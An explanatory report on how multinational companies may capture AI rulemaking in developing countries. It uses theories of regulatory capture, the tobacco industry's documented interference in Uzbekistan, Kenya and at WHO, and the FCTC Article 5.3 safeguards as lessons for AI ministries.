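# Protecting AI Rulemaking in Developing Countries from Interference by Multinational Companies

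## What is industry interference in rulemaking, and why are poorer states more exposed to it?

Rulemaking is the process by which a government turns a policy aim into binding rules. Officials draft a text, outsiders comment on it, a parliament or minister adopts it, and a regulator applies it. Developing states (low- and middle-income countries of any size, including Brazil and India) have begun to do this for artificial intelligence. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, counts more than 20 African countries with a national AI strategy or policy framework.

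Much AI technology comes from a few large foreign companies. These companies also sell governments cloud services, build the data centres that ministers want to attract, and know far more than most officials about how the products work. Developing states have good reason to want these companies' products and investment. The World Bank, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), suggests that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. A ministry writing AI rules therefore has to listen to the companies without letting them decide the rules.

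### Lobbying, interference and capture

Lobbying is any attempt to influence a public decision by contacting the people who make it. Charities, trade unions and companies all lobby. Industry interference is action by a regulated industry to block, weaken, delay or write the rules that apply to it, whether openly or covertly. A company that asks a ministry to drop a clause is both lobbying and interfering, and may be breaking no law. If it secretly pays a think tank to attack the clause in the newspapers, it is interfering but not lobbying, because it has not contacted any official. The tobacco industry's resistance to health laws is the best-documented case of interference, though people dispute how far AI resembles tobacco.

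Regulatory capture is a lasting condition in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The idea owes most of its fame to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and the state designs and runs it mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry seeks from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. One of his examples was the American railways' fight against lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for lorries serving two or more railway stations, which competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries serving only one.

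Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Its method is open to criticism because Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. He found that states set looser weight limits where farmers owned many lorries, where long rail hauls made lorries a weaker threat to the railways, and where the roads were good. The first two findings fit his theory, but the third is what one would expect from an honest highway department.

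Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as an industry consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things: an account of the public interest clear enough that a critic could prove it wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They admit that this test may lead people to miss some real cases, but they think mistaken claims of capture are far more common.

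They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still gains from the rule, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them against rivals. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended. Both could happen with AI. A licence that only the largest developers (companies that build AI models or systems) could afford would fit Stigler's account, while a reporting duty that firms weakened into a voluntary code would be corrosive capture.

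Neither definition quite covers information capture, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines as the use of excessive information, and of the costs of processing it, to gain control over a rule. Companies send so many letters, data, technical comments and legal threats that officials struggle to keep up and poorly funded groups drop out, until the agency hears from only one side. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies do not intend to manipulate anyone. In that last case it would fail the Carpenter and Moss test, which requires intent. The disagreement over intent matters for accusing a company, but a ministry that wants to protect its own drafting has to guard against information capture whether or not anyone intended it.

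### Where an AI rule can go wrong

An AI rule typically starts as a national strategy, which has no legal force but settles how the government defines the problem. If the strategy treats AI as an investment that regulation might frighten away, the drafters of the later bill will probably start from that view. Influence at this stage is hard to trace because it works through ideas. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic capture" for industry influence over research and the media. In 100 news articles, the researchers identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. Shaping narratives and knowledge was one of the two most common categories, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications. The count reflects what journalists chose to report, and the researchers do not offer it as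 a measure of how much capture occurs.

Then someone writes a first draft and chooses its definitions. A single definition can decide whether a duty to test a diagnostic system falls on the company that built it or the hospital that bought it. Outsiders seldom see this stage. Wagner quotes a corporate official who led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, with its explanatory preamble, and gave it to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before the agency had really begun its own work. The official thought the draft had a tremendous impact. American courts generally require agencies to log such contacts only after they publish a proposal, by which time the text is close to final.

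Industry can dominate the public consultations that ought to correct the balance. In a study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry took part in every rulemaking and sent more than 76 per cent of all comments. Public-interest representatives, including state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings and sent about 5 per cent of the comments. Between proposal and final rule, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it. These figures don't prove that the comments caused the changes, since an agency might propose a strict draft and expect to soften it.

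Legislators have less time to study a bill than the ministry does, and usually less technical knowledge. A company may need to persuade only the rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill and rewrites its text before a vote. It can approach legislators directly, as technology companies have done over Brazil's AI and platform bills, or through a trade group, which companies fund to speak for them collectively. It can also use a front group, which looks independent but takes its money or orders from the industry. Legislators who hear the same objection from all three may mistake it for broad opposition.

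Press attention tends to fade once the law passes and the ministry or regulator writes the implementing rules. These rules contain the thresholds, exemptions and technical standards on which the cost of compliance depends. Birhane and colleagues report that drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working with industry participation, weakened it at each stage until its human rights protections became optional. Litigation can reopen even a finished rule. Wagner describes an American rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, three of which later went to court. Two environmental organisations that had won changes earlier were not among the three, and the litigation undercut those changes.

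Enforcement is the last stage, and weak enforcement can make a good law ineffective even if its text never changes. A regulator that cannot test an AI system itself depends on the developer to report the system's faults. Officials may also expect to work for the industry later. This movement of staff between government posts and affected companies, known as the revolving door, affects every stage of the process. For example, Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

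### What makes poorer states more exposed

Most of these examples come from the United States and Europe, so capture is not limited to poor countries. But officials in poorer countries are easier to overwhelm. Wagner notes that on one EPA rule, agency staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing comments, and a contractor spent another 800. A digital ministry with two lawyers and one engineer does not have that capacity, and a few long technical submissions might be more than it can handle.

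Skilled people are scarce and companies compete for them. Okolo cites estimates that Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's AI talent, or between 5,000 and 62,000 people, a wide range that suggests the counts are rough. Only about 5 per cent of the continent's AI researchers can get the computing power they need, and most of the rest rely on shared or free tools. So even if a government asks its own universities for a second opinion, local experts may be unable to run the tests needed to check a company's claim.

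Dependence on foreign infrastructure adds another kind of pressure. Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, and Alibaba's cloud division operates in South Africa. If a government keeps its tax records on one company's servers and would need years to move them, the company can exert pressure without making threats, because officials can foresee the harm a dispute would cause. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, describes the pursuit of "AI sovereignty", which could reduce this dependence, as expensive and not always effective.

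Governments also compete for data centres. A company choosing between two neighbouring countries can ask both for tax relief, cheap power and a friendly AI law, and each government has to guess what the other will offer. The same World Bank chapter warns that generous incentives may strain public resources. They may also lead to regulatory chill, in which a government delays or drops a rule for fear of litigation, trade penalties or lost investment. Regulatory chill leaves almost no evidence because the rule never appears.

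Foreign donors often pay for drafters when a ministry lacks them. In 2023 the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million to a programme whose aims included helping at least ten countries, with a focus on sub-Saharan Africa, draft AI laws. Donor-funded drafting may be the best independent help a small government can get, and it is not industry interference. But consultants who come for six months don't answer to local voters, and they may bring a template and its assumptions. Okolo worries that global declarations on AI could press African governments to frame their policies around the priorities of Western companies, funders and multilateral bodies. She also notes that news of the 2023 programme has been sparse. If the help did not arrive, a ministry that had planned around it would be tempted to accept a company's offer instead.

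Weak lobbying laws make industry interference harder to see. A lobbying register is a public record of who met or wrote to officials, for whom and about what. If the law doesn't require one, journalists, rival companies and members of parliament have no easy way to learn that a clause changed after a private meeting.

These conditions make interference easier, but they do not show how often it succeeds. They also vary widely between countries. India and Brazil, for example, have markets that companies are reluctant to lose. Rivalry among suppliers may help smaller states, although any new supplier will have its own views on the rules. Ghana's $1 billion agreement with the United Arab Emirates for an AI hub shows that American and Chinese firms are not the only choice.

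### Why governments still have to listen

A government could respond to this risk by writing no AI rules at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, comes close to recommending this for the American legal system. He argues that capture is most likely where technology moves fast, resources are concentrated and companies know much more than regulators, and that AI has all of these features. In his view, AI-specific statutes would therefore give the largest companies a chance to entrench themselves. He would instead rely on general law, such as fraud, negligence and consumer protection, and let courts adapt it.

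Some of this is right, and a ministry should ask what its existing law already covers. But general law protects people only where courts are quick and affordable and can reach a developer on another continent. Inaction can also result from industry influence. If companies persuaded a government to drop a needed rule, that could be corrosive capture.

A government that regulates AI needs information that only the industry has. The developer knows what data it used, which failures its own tests found, and how much a proposed audit would cost. Officials who refuse to ask may demand a test that nobody can perform, or set a deadline that forces a useful hospital service to close. Companies may also support a rule for legitimate reasons. They often prefer one clear national standard to several vague ones, and a careful developer may welcome a safety duty that careless rivals have avoided. Carpenter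 and Moss stress that an industry's gain from a rule does not by itself show capture, because the gain can also be a coincidence, the result of a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

### Telling persuasion from capture

In a hypothetical case, a ministry publishes a draft rule on AI systems that banks use to decide on loans. One clause requires every developer to give the regulator all its training data. A foreign developer objects that the data include millions of people's financial records and that handing them over would breach the country's privacy act. It proposes a written summary instead, and the ministry rewrites the clause.

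Judging the change requires a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests using the aims of statutes that a legislature has passed. A country drafting its first AI law has no AI statute, but it can use its other laws and any purpose the ministry published before the company commented. Suppose that purpose was to let the regulator discover whether a system refuses people loans because of their ethnic group. If the new clause lets the regulator run its own test cases on the system, the regulator can still discover this, perhaps more easily than by sifting the data, and the company's objection has improved the rule. If the clause provides only the summary, the regulator will see only the developer's account, and the rule serves its purpose less well.

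That would still not explain why the ministry did it. An overworked official might have made a mistake. Dated drafts, meeting notes and the other comments would help. If the privacy authority and a university statistician had independently raised the same objection, the ministry would have had good grounds to act even without the company. It would look much worse if the summary first appeared in the draft after an unrecorded meeting, if no official could explain the choice, and if the company had told the minister that its planned data centre depended on the clause. Identical wording would be weak evidence of interference, since officials borrow good drafting from anyone.

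A leaked company memo wouldn't be enough to prove capture either. Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind America's new railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. Proof of capture also requires evidence of what the regulator then did.

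Even the worst version of the loan case would show successful interference with only one clause. Capture requires a pattern, so an investigator would also look for the same drift in other clauses, in the implementing rules and in the cases the regulator chose not to bring. The investigator would need records that officials made at the time. Without them, a ministry could not show that it had been persuaded honestly, even if it had.

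## How did tobacco companies shape laws in developing countries?

Few ministries keep records that good, but the tobacco companies' own files fill much of the gap. Lawsuits in the United States opened those files in the 1990s. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (2016), a leak brought a few thousand secret documents to a tobacco control researcher in 1994. Millions more followed in 1998 under a settlement between the industry and the attorneys general of 46 states. American litigation also opened the archive that British American Tobacco (BAT) kept in a depository in Guildford, in southern England.

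The files contain plans, faxes and briefing notes that staff wrote for one another, so a researcher can compare what a company told a minister with what its managers were telling each other that week. The record is incomplete, though. Gilmore (2005), in *Tobacco and Transition*, a doctoral thesis on the industry in the former Soviet Union, points out that the American companies' papers give no details of smuggling, while BAT's suggest that all the big companies took part in it. She thinks American lawyers probably vetted their clients' files more closely before handing them over. If so, a lack of incriminating papers in a company's archive is weak evidence that it behaved well.

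### The campaign against the World Health Organization

Many small health ministries rely on the World Health Organization (WHO) for expertise they cannot afford, so a tobacco company that weakened WHO could hope to weaken health law in dozens of countries at once. In the summer of 1999, an internal report warned WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, that newly opened tobacco industry files showed signs of such an effort. According to The Communication Initiative's *Tobacco Industry Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities at the WHO*, she then assembled a committee of experts to search the files.

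The committee published *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* in July 2000. It concluded that the companies had worked for many years with "the deliberate purpose of subverting" WHO's tobacco work, and that the effort was well financed and usually invisible. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, lists the main methods in the 260-page report. The companies cultivated WHO's staff and advisers and placed their own consultants inside the organisation. They tried to move its money to other priorities and courted other UN bodies, including the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), as a counterweight. They also used supposedly independent people and groups to discredit WHO. Godlee's news report at the time, *Tobacco industry's smoke screen blown*, quoted the committee's remark that the industry's resistance was no surprise. The files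 added details of its scale, intensity and tactics.

### Uzbekistan, 1994

In the best-documented national case, President Islam Karimov's government was selling Uzbekistan's state tobacco industry to BAT in 1994, in what was then the largest foreign investment in Central Asia. *The invisible hand* (Gilmore, McKee and Collin, 2007) describes how BAT had worked to avoid a competitive tender. The company expected to gain a monopoly on production.

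British American Tobacco's (BAT) plans for Uzbekistan depended on advertising. *British American Tobacco's erosion of health legislation in Uzbekistan* (Gilmore, Collin and McKee, 2006) reports that company visitors in July 1993 had seen just one electronic billboard in the whole country. Gilmore's thesis gives a longer account. BAT forecast that annual sales would rise from 22 billion to 32 billion cigarettes between 1993 and 1999, partly because it expected more women to smoke as the stigma faded. Its financial advisers, Schroders, said BAT would need the government to promise not to restrict tobacco advertising for seven years.

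In July 1994 the chief sanitary doctor, T. I. Iskandarov, issued Health Decree 30, which banned tobacco advertising outright. BAT learned of it on 25 August and had counter-arguments ready within a day. Sharon Boyse, who managed smoking issues for the company, told colleagues that the limits on smoking in public places were "quite reasonable compared to what we normally have to face". She was worried about the advertising ban and the caps on tar and nicotine.

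Two days after the news arrived, BAT representatives met an official from the Cabinet of Ministers and asked him to cancel the decree or suspend it for six months. They warned that the investment would be difficult if the decree stood. In a meeting three days later, they told Iskandarov himself that scientists still disputed whether smoking caused disease, and that advertising a mature product only moved smokers from one brand to another. At the same time, BAT's own planners were writing about the consumption the company "could immediately stimulate", partly through marketing.

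Iskandarov would not withdraw the decree. Within days BAT had written its own version, which Gilmore sets beside the original.

| Subject | Iskandarov's decree | BAT's redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Banned in all media | Restricted under an attached code |
| Tar and nicotine | No cigarette above 15 mg of tar or 1 mg of nicotine, from the day of issue | Average tar of all cigarettes sold to fall to 20 mg over ten years |
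| Filterless cigarettes | Manufacture banned | Filter cigarettes to be "introduced into the market" |
| Smoking in public places | Banned in public places, on transport and in health and educational institutions | Banned only in health care and children's institutions; colleges and universities dropped |
| Health effects | Smoking can worsen ulcers and other diseases | Smoking "has been claimed to" worsen them |
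| Pack warning | Required, in the name of Uzbekistan's health ministry | Required, in the name of an unspecified "Ministry of Health" |

Some of the changes mattered more than they appear to. A limit on the average across all sales would not have capped any single brand, so the strongest cigarettes could have stayed on sale. Taking the country's name off the warning made the packs easier to export. BAT did have one reasonable objection, which was that a limit that applied from the day of issue would have shut the local factory, because it lacked the materials to make filtered cigarettes at the time. A phase-in of a year or two would have solved this, but BAT asked for ten years and a weaker limit at the end.

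Iskandarov refused again in September, and BAT gave up on the health ministry. It turned to the first deputy prime minister, Djurabekov, whom Karimov had put in charge of the joint venture. On 19 September an unsigned order for Djurabekov to issue in the cabinet's name was faxed through BAT's Tashkent office. Gilmore thinks BAT may have drafted it. The order required the health ministry to amend the decree, cancelled the limits on tar, filterless cigarettes and smoking in public places, and replaced the advertising ban with a code. The ministry offered a two-year exemption instead, which BAT rejected as too little. Officials then warned Karimov in writing that without a suitable amendment BAT would probably not invest, the cigarette industry would collapse, and Uzbekistan's reputation among investors would suffer. BAT demanded an amended decree by 31 October. It completed the deal and made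 its first payment in November.

BAT later announced the code as a joint achievement with the government and a sign of its responsible attitude, without mentioning the decree it had replaced. Parliament tightened the law on direct advertising in 1998 and 2002. But ten years after the deal, Gilmore found no effective restriction on smoking in public and no required health warning, even though BAT's own redraft had kept the warning.

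BAT was also advising the government on tobacco tax. According to an internal note, one proposal was meant "to hit Marlboro", the main brand of its rival Philip Morris. The note's writer worried about keeping officials' confidence that he was "trying to be objective in helping them". BAT told the government that raising taxes quickly would shrink the market, but not that higher rates would raise revenue. Excise on cigarettes fell by half, and a BAT employee reported that the company had reorganised the tax "exactly as we wanted". Such drafting help is free for a ministry, and the officials who accepted it apparently took it for neutral expertise.

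This case passes the Carpenter and Moss test more clearly than most. Iskandarov's decree provides a public-health standard written before BAT objected, and the files show the policy shift, BAT's intent and the actions that plausibly caused the shift. Karimov's government had an economic reason to choose investment over health, since BAT accounted for more than a third of all foreign direct investment in Uzbekistan between 1992 and 2000. But that choice is hard to defend as legitimate, because officials made it after BAT had misinformed them about the effects of smoking, and voters could not object. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study reveals how BAT lobbied to kill off groundbreaking tobacco legislation* (2006) adds that people inside the country corroborated the findings but could not be named, because tobacco control workers there had suffered harassment and torture.

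The effect on smoking is harder to establish. Cigarette sales rose by 50.5 per cent between 1990 and 1996, but that period starts four years before the deal, and Uzbekistan had no reliable figures on how many people smoked. Tobacco advertising had also begun to spread before BAT invested, so Gilmore concludes that a country should pass its health law before selling its tobacco factories.

### Kenya, 1994

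BAT had long had a monopoly in Kenya when a competitor, Mastermind Tobacco Kenya, entered the market and gave tobacco farmers a second buyer. BAT paid its growers less than any other leaf company in Africa, so it had reason to fear that they would sell elsewhere. It drafted a law that compelled farmers to sell to BAT, and used its close links with the country's political leaders to get the government to pass it. Ministers publicly defended tobacco growing as vital to the economy.

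The 254 Report's *Industry Writes the Law, Government Takes the Credit* quotes a fax that BAT staff sent to London in 1994: "The law was actually drafted by us". The fax also congratulated the government on its wisdom. An employee reporting to head office has a motive to exaggerate, but the fax described an existing law that did what BAT wanted, whereas Olney's letter to the railway president only made a prediction.

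A buyer may have a fair reason to want such a rule, because a company that gives farmers seed and fertiliser on credit loses money when they sell the crop to someone else. A contract could protect that loan without closing the market. The Kenyan law tied the growers to the company and entrenched their low pay, which is close to Stigler's description of an industry using the state to keep out a rival. BAT Kenya's *Tobacco growing* page, which describes work with more than 5,000 farmers, still refers to the 1994 rules as an interim measure until the country adopts a national framework.

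Tobacco Tactics' *Kenya- BAT's Tactics to Undermine the Tobacco Control Regulations* reports that Kenya's Tobacco Control Act of 2007 took more than 13 years to pass, and that the public health ministry blamed the delay largely on intimidation and interference by the industry.

### Methods that recur

In both countries BAT found allies in the parts of government that wanted investment or revenue. Other companies have done the same. Georgia adopted standardised cigarette packaging, which removes most branding, in January 2018. The industry and its allies then lobbied the ministries of finance and economy and the business ombudsman to support a postponement. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), a scorecard that civil society groups compile from public information, records three postponements, the last to April 2025. BAT recognised early on that revenue could weaken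 a government's support for regulation. *The many meanings of evidence*, a study of health policy in Cambodia, quotes a 1993 BAT plan which predicted that the government's income from tobacco advertising would "in the short term, delay anti-smoking initiatives".

Tobacco growers make sympathetic allies because ministers who distrust a cigarette company may still listen to farmers. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Kenya- Timeline*, on 3 November 2011 BAT Kenya, Mastermind, Alliance One and the Kenya Tobacco Farmers Association sent the health ministry's Tobacco Control Board a 32-page memorandum of objections to planned regulations. The association signed openly alongside the companies, so the memorandum alone does not show that it was a front group. Farmers can share their buyers' fears unprompted, and a ministry would do better to ask who funds an association than to guess.

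Tobacco companies also offered voluntary codes before binding laws could take effect. Uzbekistan's 1994 code followed a Russian one that the companies had written together, and was even looser. In Africa the industry promoted "Courtesy of Choice", under which restaurants and hotels set aside areas for smokers. *Implementation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in Africa* describes the scheme's aim as heading off smoke-free laws. Companies can choose the terms of a voluntary code and nobody can fine them for breaking it, though it can sound like progress to a ministry with no inspectors.

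Charity gives a company access to officials whom it could not easily lobby. In March 2025, the chief executive of Philip Morris International (PMI) handed the Philippine First Lady a symbolic key at the presidential palace to mark the company's donation of four mobile laboratories. The secretaries of health and social welfare attended. A 2010 Philippine rule limits officials' contact with the industry to what regulation strictly requires.

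Companies also pay for travel. In May 2023 a Brazilian senator went on a sponsored trip to a PMI plant in Bologna that makes heated tobacco products. That October the senator introduced a bill to legalise e-cigarettes, which Brazil had banned in 2009, and admitted that the industry had helped to draft it. That admission is stronger evidence of industry influence than the trip, which may not have changed the senator's mind, since companies tend to invite people who already lean their way. Other payments are more troubling. *Sabotage, Deceit*, by the industry watchdog STOP, which co-publishes the Index, counts 236 potentially questionable payments by BAT in ten countries between 2008 and 2013.

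Commissioned research lets an industry make its case through outside researchers. In May 1983, under an industry effort called Project Hauser, the researcher McInerney presented one of two "separate and independent studies" to senior FAO staff and selected delegates from developing countries. He stressed farm jobs, export profits and tax revenue. *Manage and mitigate punitive regulatory measures, enhance the corporate image* notes that the studies circulated in the same period as a conference paper on deforestation caused by tobacco farming in Kenya. The studies' figures may have been right, but delegates needed to know who was behind them, and a study of benefits alone could not show whether tobacco left a country better off.

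If a law passes anyway, a company can go to court. The industry challenged Kenya's 2007 Act, and the case led to the suspension of the Act's ban on smoking in public. A company can gain from such a challenge even if it loses, because it keeps selling under the old rules while the case is pending. Governments sometimes lose. Panama's Supreme Court struck down a ban on e-cigarettes after a challenge in August 2023 because the bill had received too few votes in its third debate.

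Tobacco companies can also delay a law without going to court. A 2013 Bangladeshi law required picture warnings on the upper half of every pack, but in May 2022 manufacturers were still printing them on the lower half. *Tobacco industry interference* (Shahriar, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this mainly to direct lobbying by the cigarette manufacturers' association and BAT Bangladesh. Makers of bidis, the cheap hand-rolled cigarettes that many poorer smokers buy, did not oppose the warnings.

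### The arguments companies used

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), the study Smith and McDaniel were commenting on, looked for a common pattern in this conduct. It analysed 65 published papers on the industry's efforts to influence tobacco taxes and marketing rules, and drew its categories from those papers rather than from a theory of business strategy. The "dystopia" is the bleak future that companies predict if a health measure passes.

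The model covers both what companies do and what they argue. Their actions include building coalitions, managing information, taking part in policymaking, going to court and illicit trade. *Looking back and planning ahead*, which applies the model to New Zealand, lists the costs that companies claim a measure would have for the economy, law enforcement, the law, politics and governance, and social justice. According to the paper, companies usually try first to keep a measure off the agenda, then to delay and weaken it. After it is adopted, they work to overturn it or fail to comply.

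BAT's case against Decree 30 fits this pattern closely. The company argued that the decree would cause the local industry to collapse and put leaf farmers in crisis, restrict its commercial freedom to market a legal product, and be undermined by a flood of imports. Tobacco firms can also argue that regulation is unfair. The group behind the Panamanian case argued that the ban deprived 200,000 adult smokers of a less harmful alternative.

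Predictions like these can be true even when an interested party makes them. BAT Kenya argues on its *Regulation* page that sudden tax rises create price gaps between neighbouring countries and so encourage smuggling, and that can happen. Officials need to ask how large the effect would be, what evidence supports it, and whether the company has left out the benefits. They should also look at the company's own conduct. In Uzbekistan, BAT urged the government to police untaxed imports and introduce tax stamps, then asked to be exempt from the stamps for 12 to 18 months, saying its factory needed time to install equipment. Gilmore, who found extensive signs of BAT's involvement in smuggling across the region, thinks the company probably wanted to keep smuggling in the meantime. This is her inference, but a ministry that knew of it would have treated the request differently.

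The industry's arguments can also do harm after the dispute over a law ends. Smith and McDaniel warn that the industry's long effort to create doubt, through paid researchers and its own organisations and journals, can weaken public trust in science and government. A health ministry that wins one dispute may then find it harder to convince people of its next warning.

### Industry conduct since 2023

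Assunta published the 2025 Index in November 2025, the same month that the member states of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) met in Geneva. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Most of her examples date from April 2023 to March 2025, and many involve parliaments, where rules on contact with the industry are often weaker than in ministries. In October 2023, Malaysia's parliament passed a tobacco law without a clause that would have banned sales to anyone born in 2007 or later. The deputy health minister admitted that the tobacco and vaping industry had successfully lobbied to remove the clause.

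Much of the companies' recent pressure has been for lighter rules and lower taxes on e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches than on cigarettes. The day after Argentina banned electronic smoking devices in March 2023, PMI's subsidiary there announced that it was suspending a $300 million investment. The next month, a deputy introduced a bill to legalise the devices. Kenya gave way to similar pressure from BAT, which had also used a factory to bargain over a health label in Uzbekistan thirty years earlier. Letters obtained by journalists and summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre show BAT saying it would withdraw investment from a new factory in Nairobi. The government then let it sell pouches with smaller warnings that did not mention potentially cancer-causing substances.

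Assunta finds that companies also now prefer to describe some of their charity as "sustainability", and that they offer environment ministries and town councils beach clean-ups, tree planting and schemes for collecting cigarette butts. Treaty members warned in a decision that programmes which make producers responsible for their waste can serve as publicity for the industry and give it a way into policymaking. Such a programme may still be worth having if the company's only role is to pay for it. Finland first gave the industry a central role in managing butts but, after campaigners complained, handed collection to the municipalities and made the companies pay for it.

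The Index relies on public sources and on groups that campaign against tobacco. It will miss hidden contact, and some of the meetings it lists may have changed nothing. Its cases show that the old methods are still in use, but they reveal far less about what was said in private than the Guildford files do for the 1990s.

### Attempts that failed

Nobody knows how often interference fails, because researchers who search the archives seldom write about lobbying that a ministry quietly ignored. Gilmore is confident that BAT's behaviour in Uzbekistan was typical of its conduct in the region, because she searched the files for the whole former Soviet Union before choosing her cases. Her claim is about what BAT tried to do, not how often it succeeded. The Uzbek files on tax end in 1995, when BAT was still hoping for the import duties it had requested.

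People who have looked for failed attempts by the tobacco industry to influence laws have found some. In Ghana, industry allies approached members of parliament one by one to stop a rise in tobacco tax, but parliament passed the increase in May 2023. Philip Morris invited 12 members of Colombia's congress to its Swiss research centre during the final debate on an e-cigarette law in March 2024. The trip fell through, and the law passed in May. When BAT's Pakistani subsidiary asked to make packs of ten cigarettes for export to Sudan, the prime minister agreed, but the health ministry refused to change the law that forbade them.

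In Nigeria, tobacco companies helped delay a tobacco control law by two years but did not stop it. According to *Analysis of tobacco control policies in Nigeria*, President Goodluck Jonathan left a tobacco bill unsigned in 2013 under pressure from the industry and from ministries that wanted to lead parts of the work themselves. The health ministry prepared another version, civil society groups kept pressing, and Jonathan signed it on 27 May 2015, shortly before he left office.

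In January 2018 a group of campaigners wrote to Ethiopia's health minister that health advocates had won almost every such fight, including those in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria. *Adopting a WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control-Based Tobacco Control Law* reproduces the claim. The campaigners had reason to stress success because they were trying to encourage a minister under pressure. Kenya's law still allows designated smoking areas, so it is a partial win at best.

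Japan Tobacco International bought 71 per cent of Ethiopia's state tobacco enterprise in 2016 and 2017. *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* found that the sale contract obliged the government to consult the enterprise before changing tobacco tax or law, whereas BAT had to press the Uzbek government for weeks to get Decree 30 changed. Ethiopia still passed a strong tobacco law in 2019, which requires disclosure of officials' dealings with the industry. In 2024 its customs commission ended an agreement with Japan Tobacco, saying it conflicted with Article 5.3.

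## What safeguards did governments build against the tobacco industry?

Ethiopia's customs commission relied on Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) when it ended its agreement with Japan Tobacco. The one-sentence article requires governments that set and carry out tobacco control policies to "act to protect these policies" from the tobacco industry's commercial and other vested interests, "in accordance with national law". Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) counts 183 parties to the treaty, so most developing states have accepted this duty.

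### What Article 5.3 requires

The words "shall act" create a legal obligation for states, but each government chooses how to meet it. The obligation does not bind companies, so a cigarette manufacturer that lobbies a minister in private does not break the treaty, though a government with no protection against such lobbying might.

The treaty's members adopted Guidelines in 2008 to explain the clause, and WHO (2011) published the full text. The Guidelines apply to officials and employees of national, provincial and municipal bodies, to semi-public institutions, and to anyone acting on their behalf. A consultant who drafts a tobacco bill for a ministry therefore has the same duties as the ministry's own staff. The Guidelines also cover legislators and judges who help set or carry out tobacco policy.

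The phrase "in accordance with national law" in Article 5.3 limits the means a government may use. A government cannot cite the article to override its own constitution, for example by denying a company a fair hearing. The Guidelines apply the same limit to particular measures. Governments should ban political donations from the industry or require full disclosure of them, depending on what their constitutions allow, and companies do not have to reveal legally protected trade secrets. The phrase should not be read as permission to do nothing until the law changes, because that would leave "shall act" with almost no meaning.

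Other laws can still conflict with these safeguards. India's Companies Act requires large businesses to spend 2 per cent of their net profits on social causes, while the Guidelines call on governments to curb such spending by tobacco companies. Indian interviewees in *Advancing whole-of-government approaches to tobacco control* (Barry, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) said they found the two hard to reconcile.

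The Guidelines have less legal force than Article 5.3 itself. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2013) is meant to help governments meet their obligations, and it only encourages them to follow its recommendations as far as national law allows. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argues that the Guidelines still matter legally because states must perform treaties in good faith, and so must take the Guidelines into account when interpreting Article 5.3.

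In *British American Tobacco Kenya Ltd v Cabinet Secretary* (2016), a judge of the High Court of Kenya went further and treated the Guidelines as binding on states, because she took them for regulations that WHO had made under its own constitution. That reasoning is doubtful, since the treaty's members adopted the Guidelines themselves and chose the word "encouraged". A ministry that wants enforceable limits on contact would do better to write them into its own law.

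### The eight recommendations

The Guidelines start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy, because the industry's product is addictive, kills people and deepens poverty. The principle would therefore apply even to a tobacco company that had never misled anyone, because the company needs people to smoke and the health ministry needs them to stop. Under the Guidelines, officials should treat tobacco companies as opponents of the policy, whereas most government departments treat companies as stakeholders they ought to consult.

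Eight recommendations follow, which *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) breaks down into 34 smaller ones. The first is that health officials should teach colleagues in every branch of government, and the public, about the harm tobacco does and the methods the industry uses, including front groups. The Uzbek officials who mistook BAT's tax advice for neutral expertise needed this kind of training.

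Officials usually agree to see a company if they have time, but under the second recommendation they should refuse to meet a tobacco company unless the meeting is strictly necessary to regulate the industry or its products. They should hold any necessary meeting in public where possible, or at least announce it and release the record. They should also correct anyone who presents the meeting as a sign of partnership.

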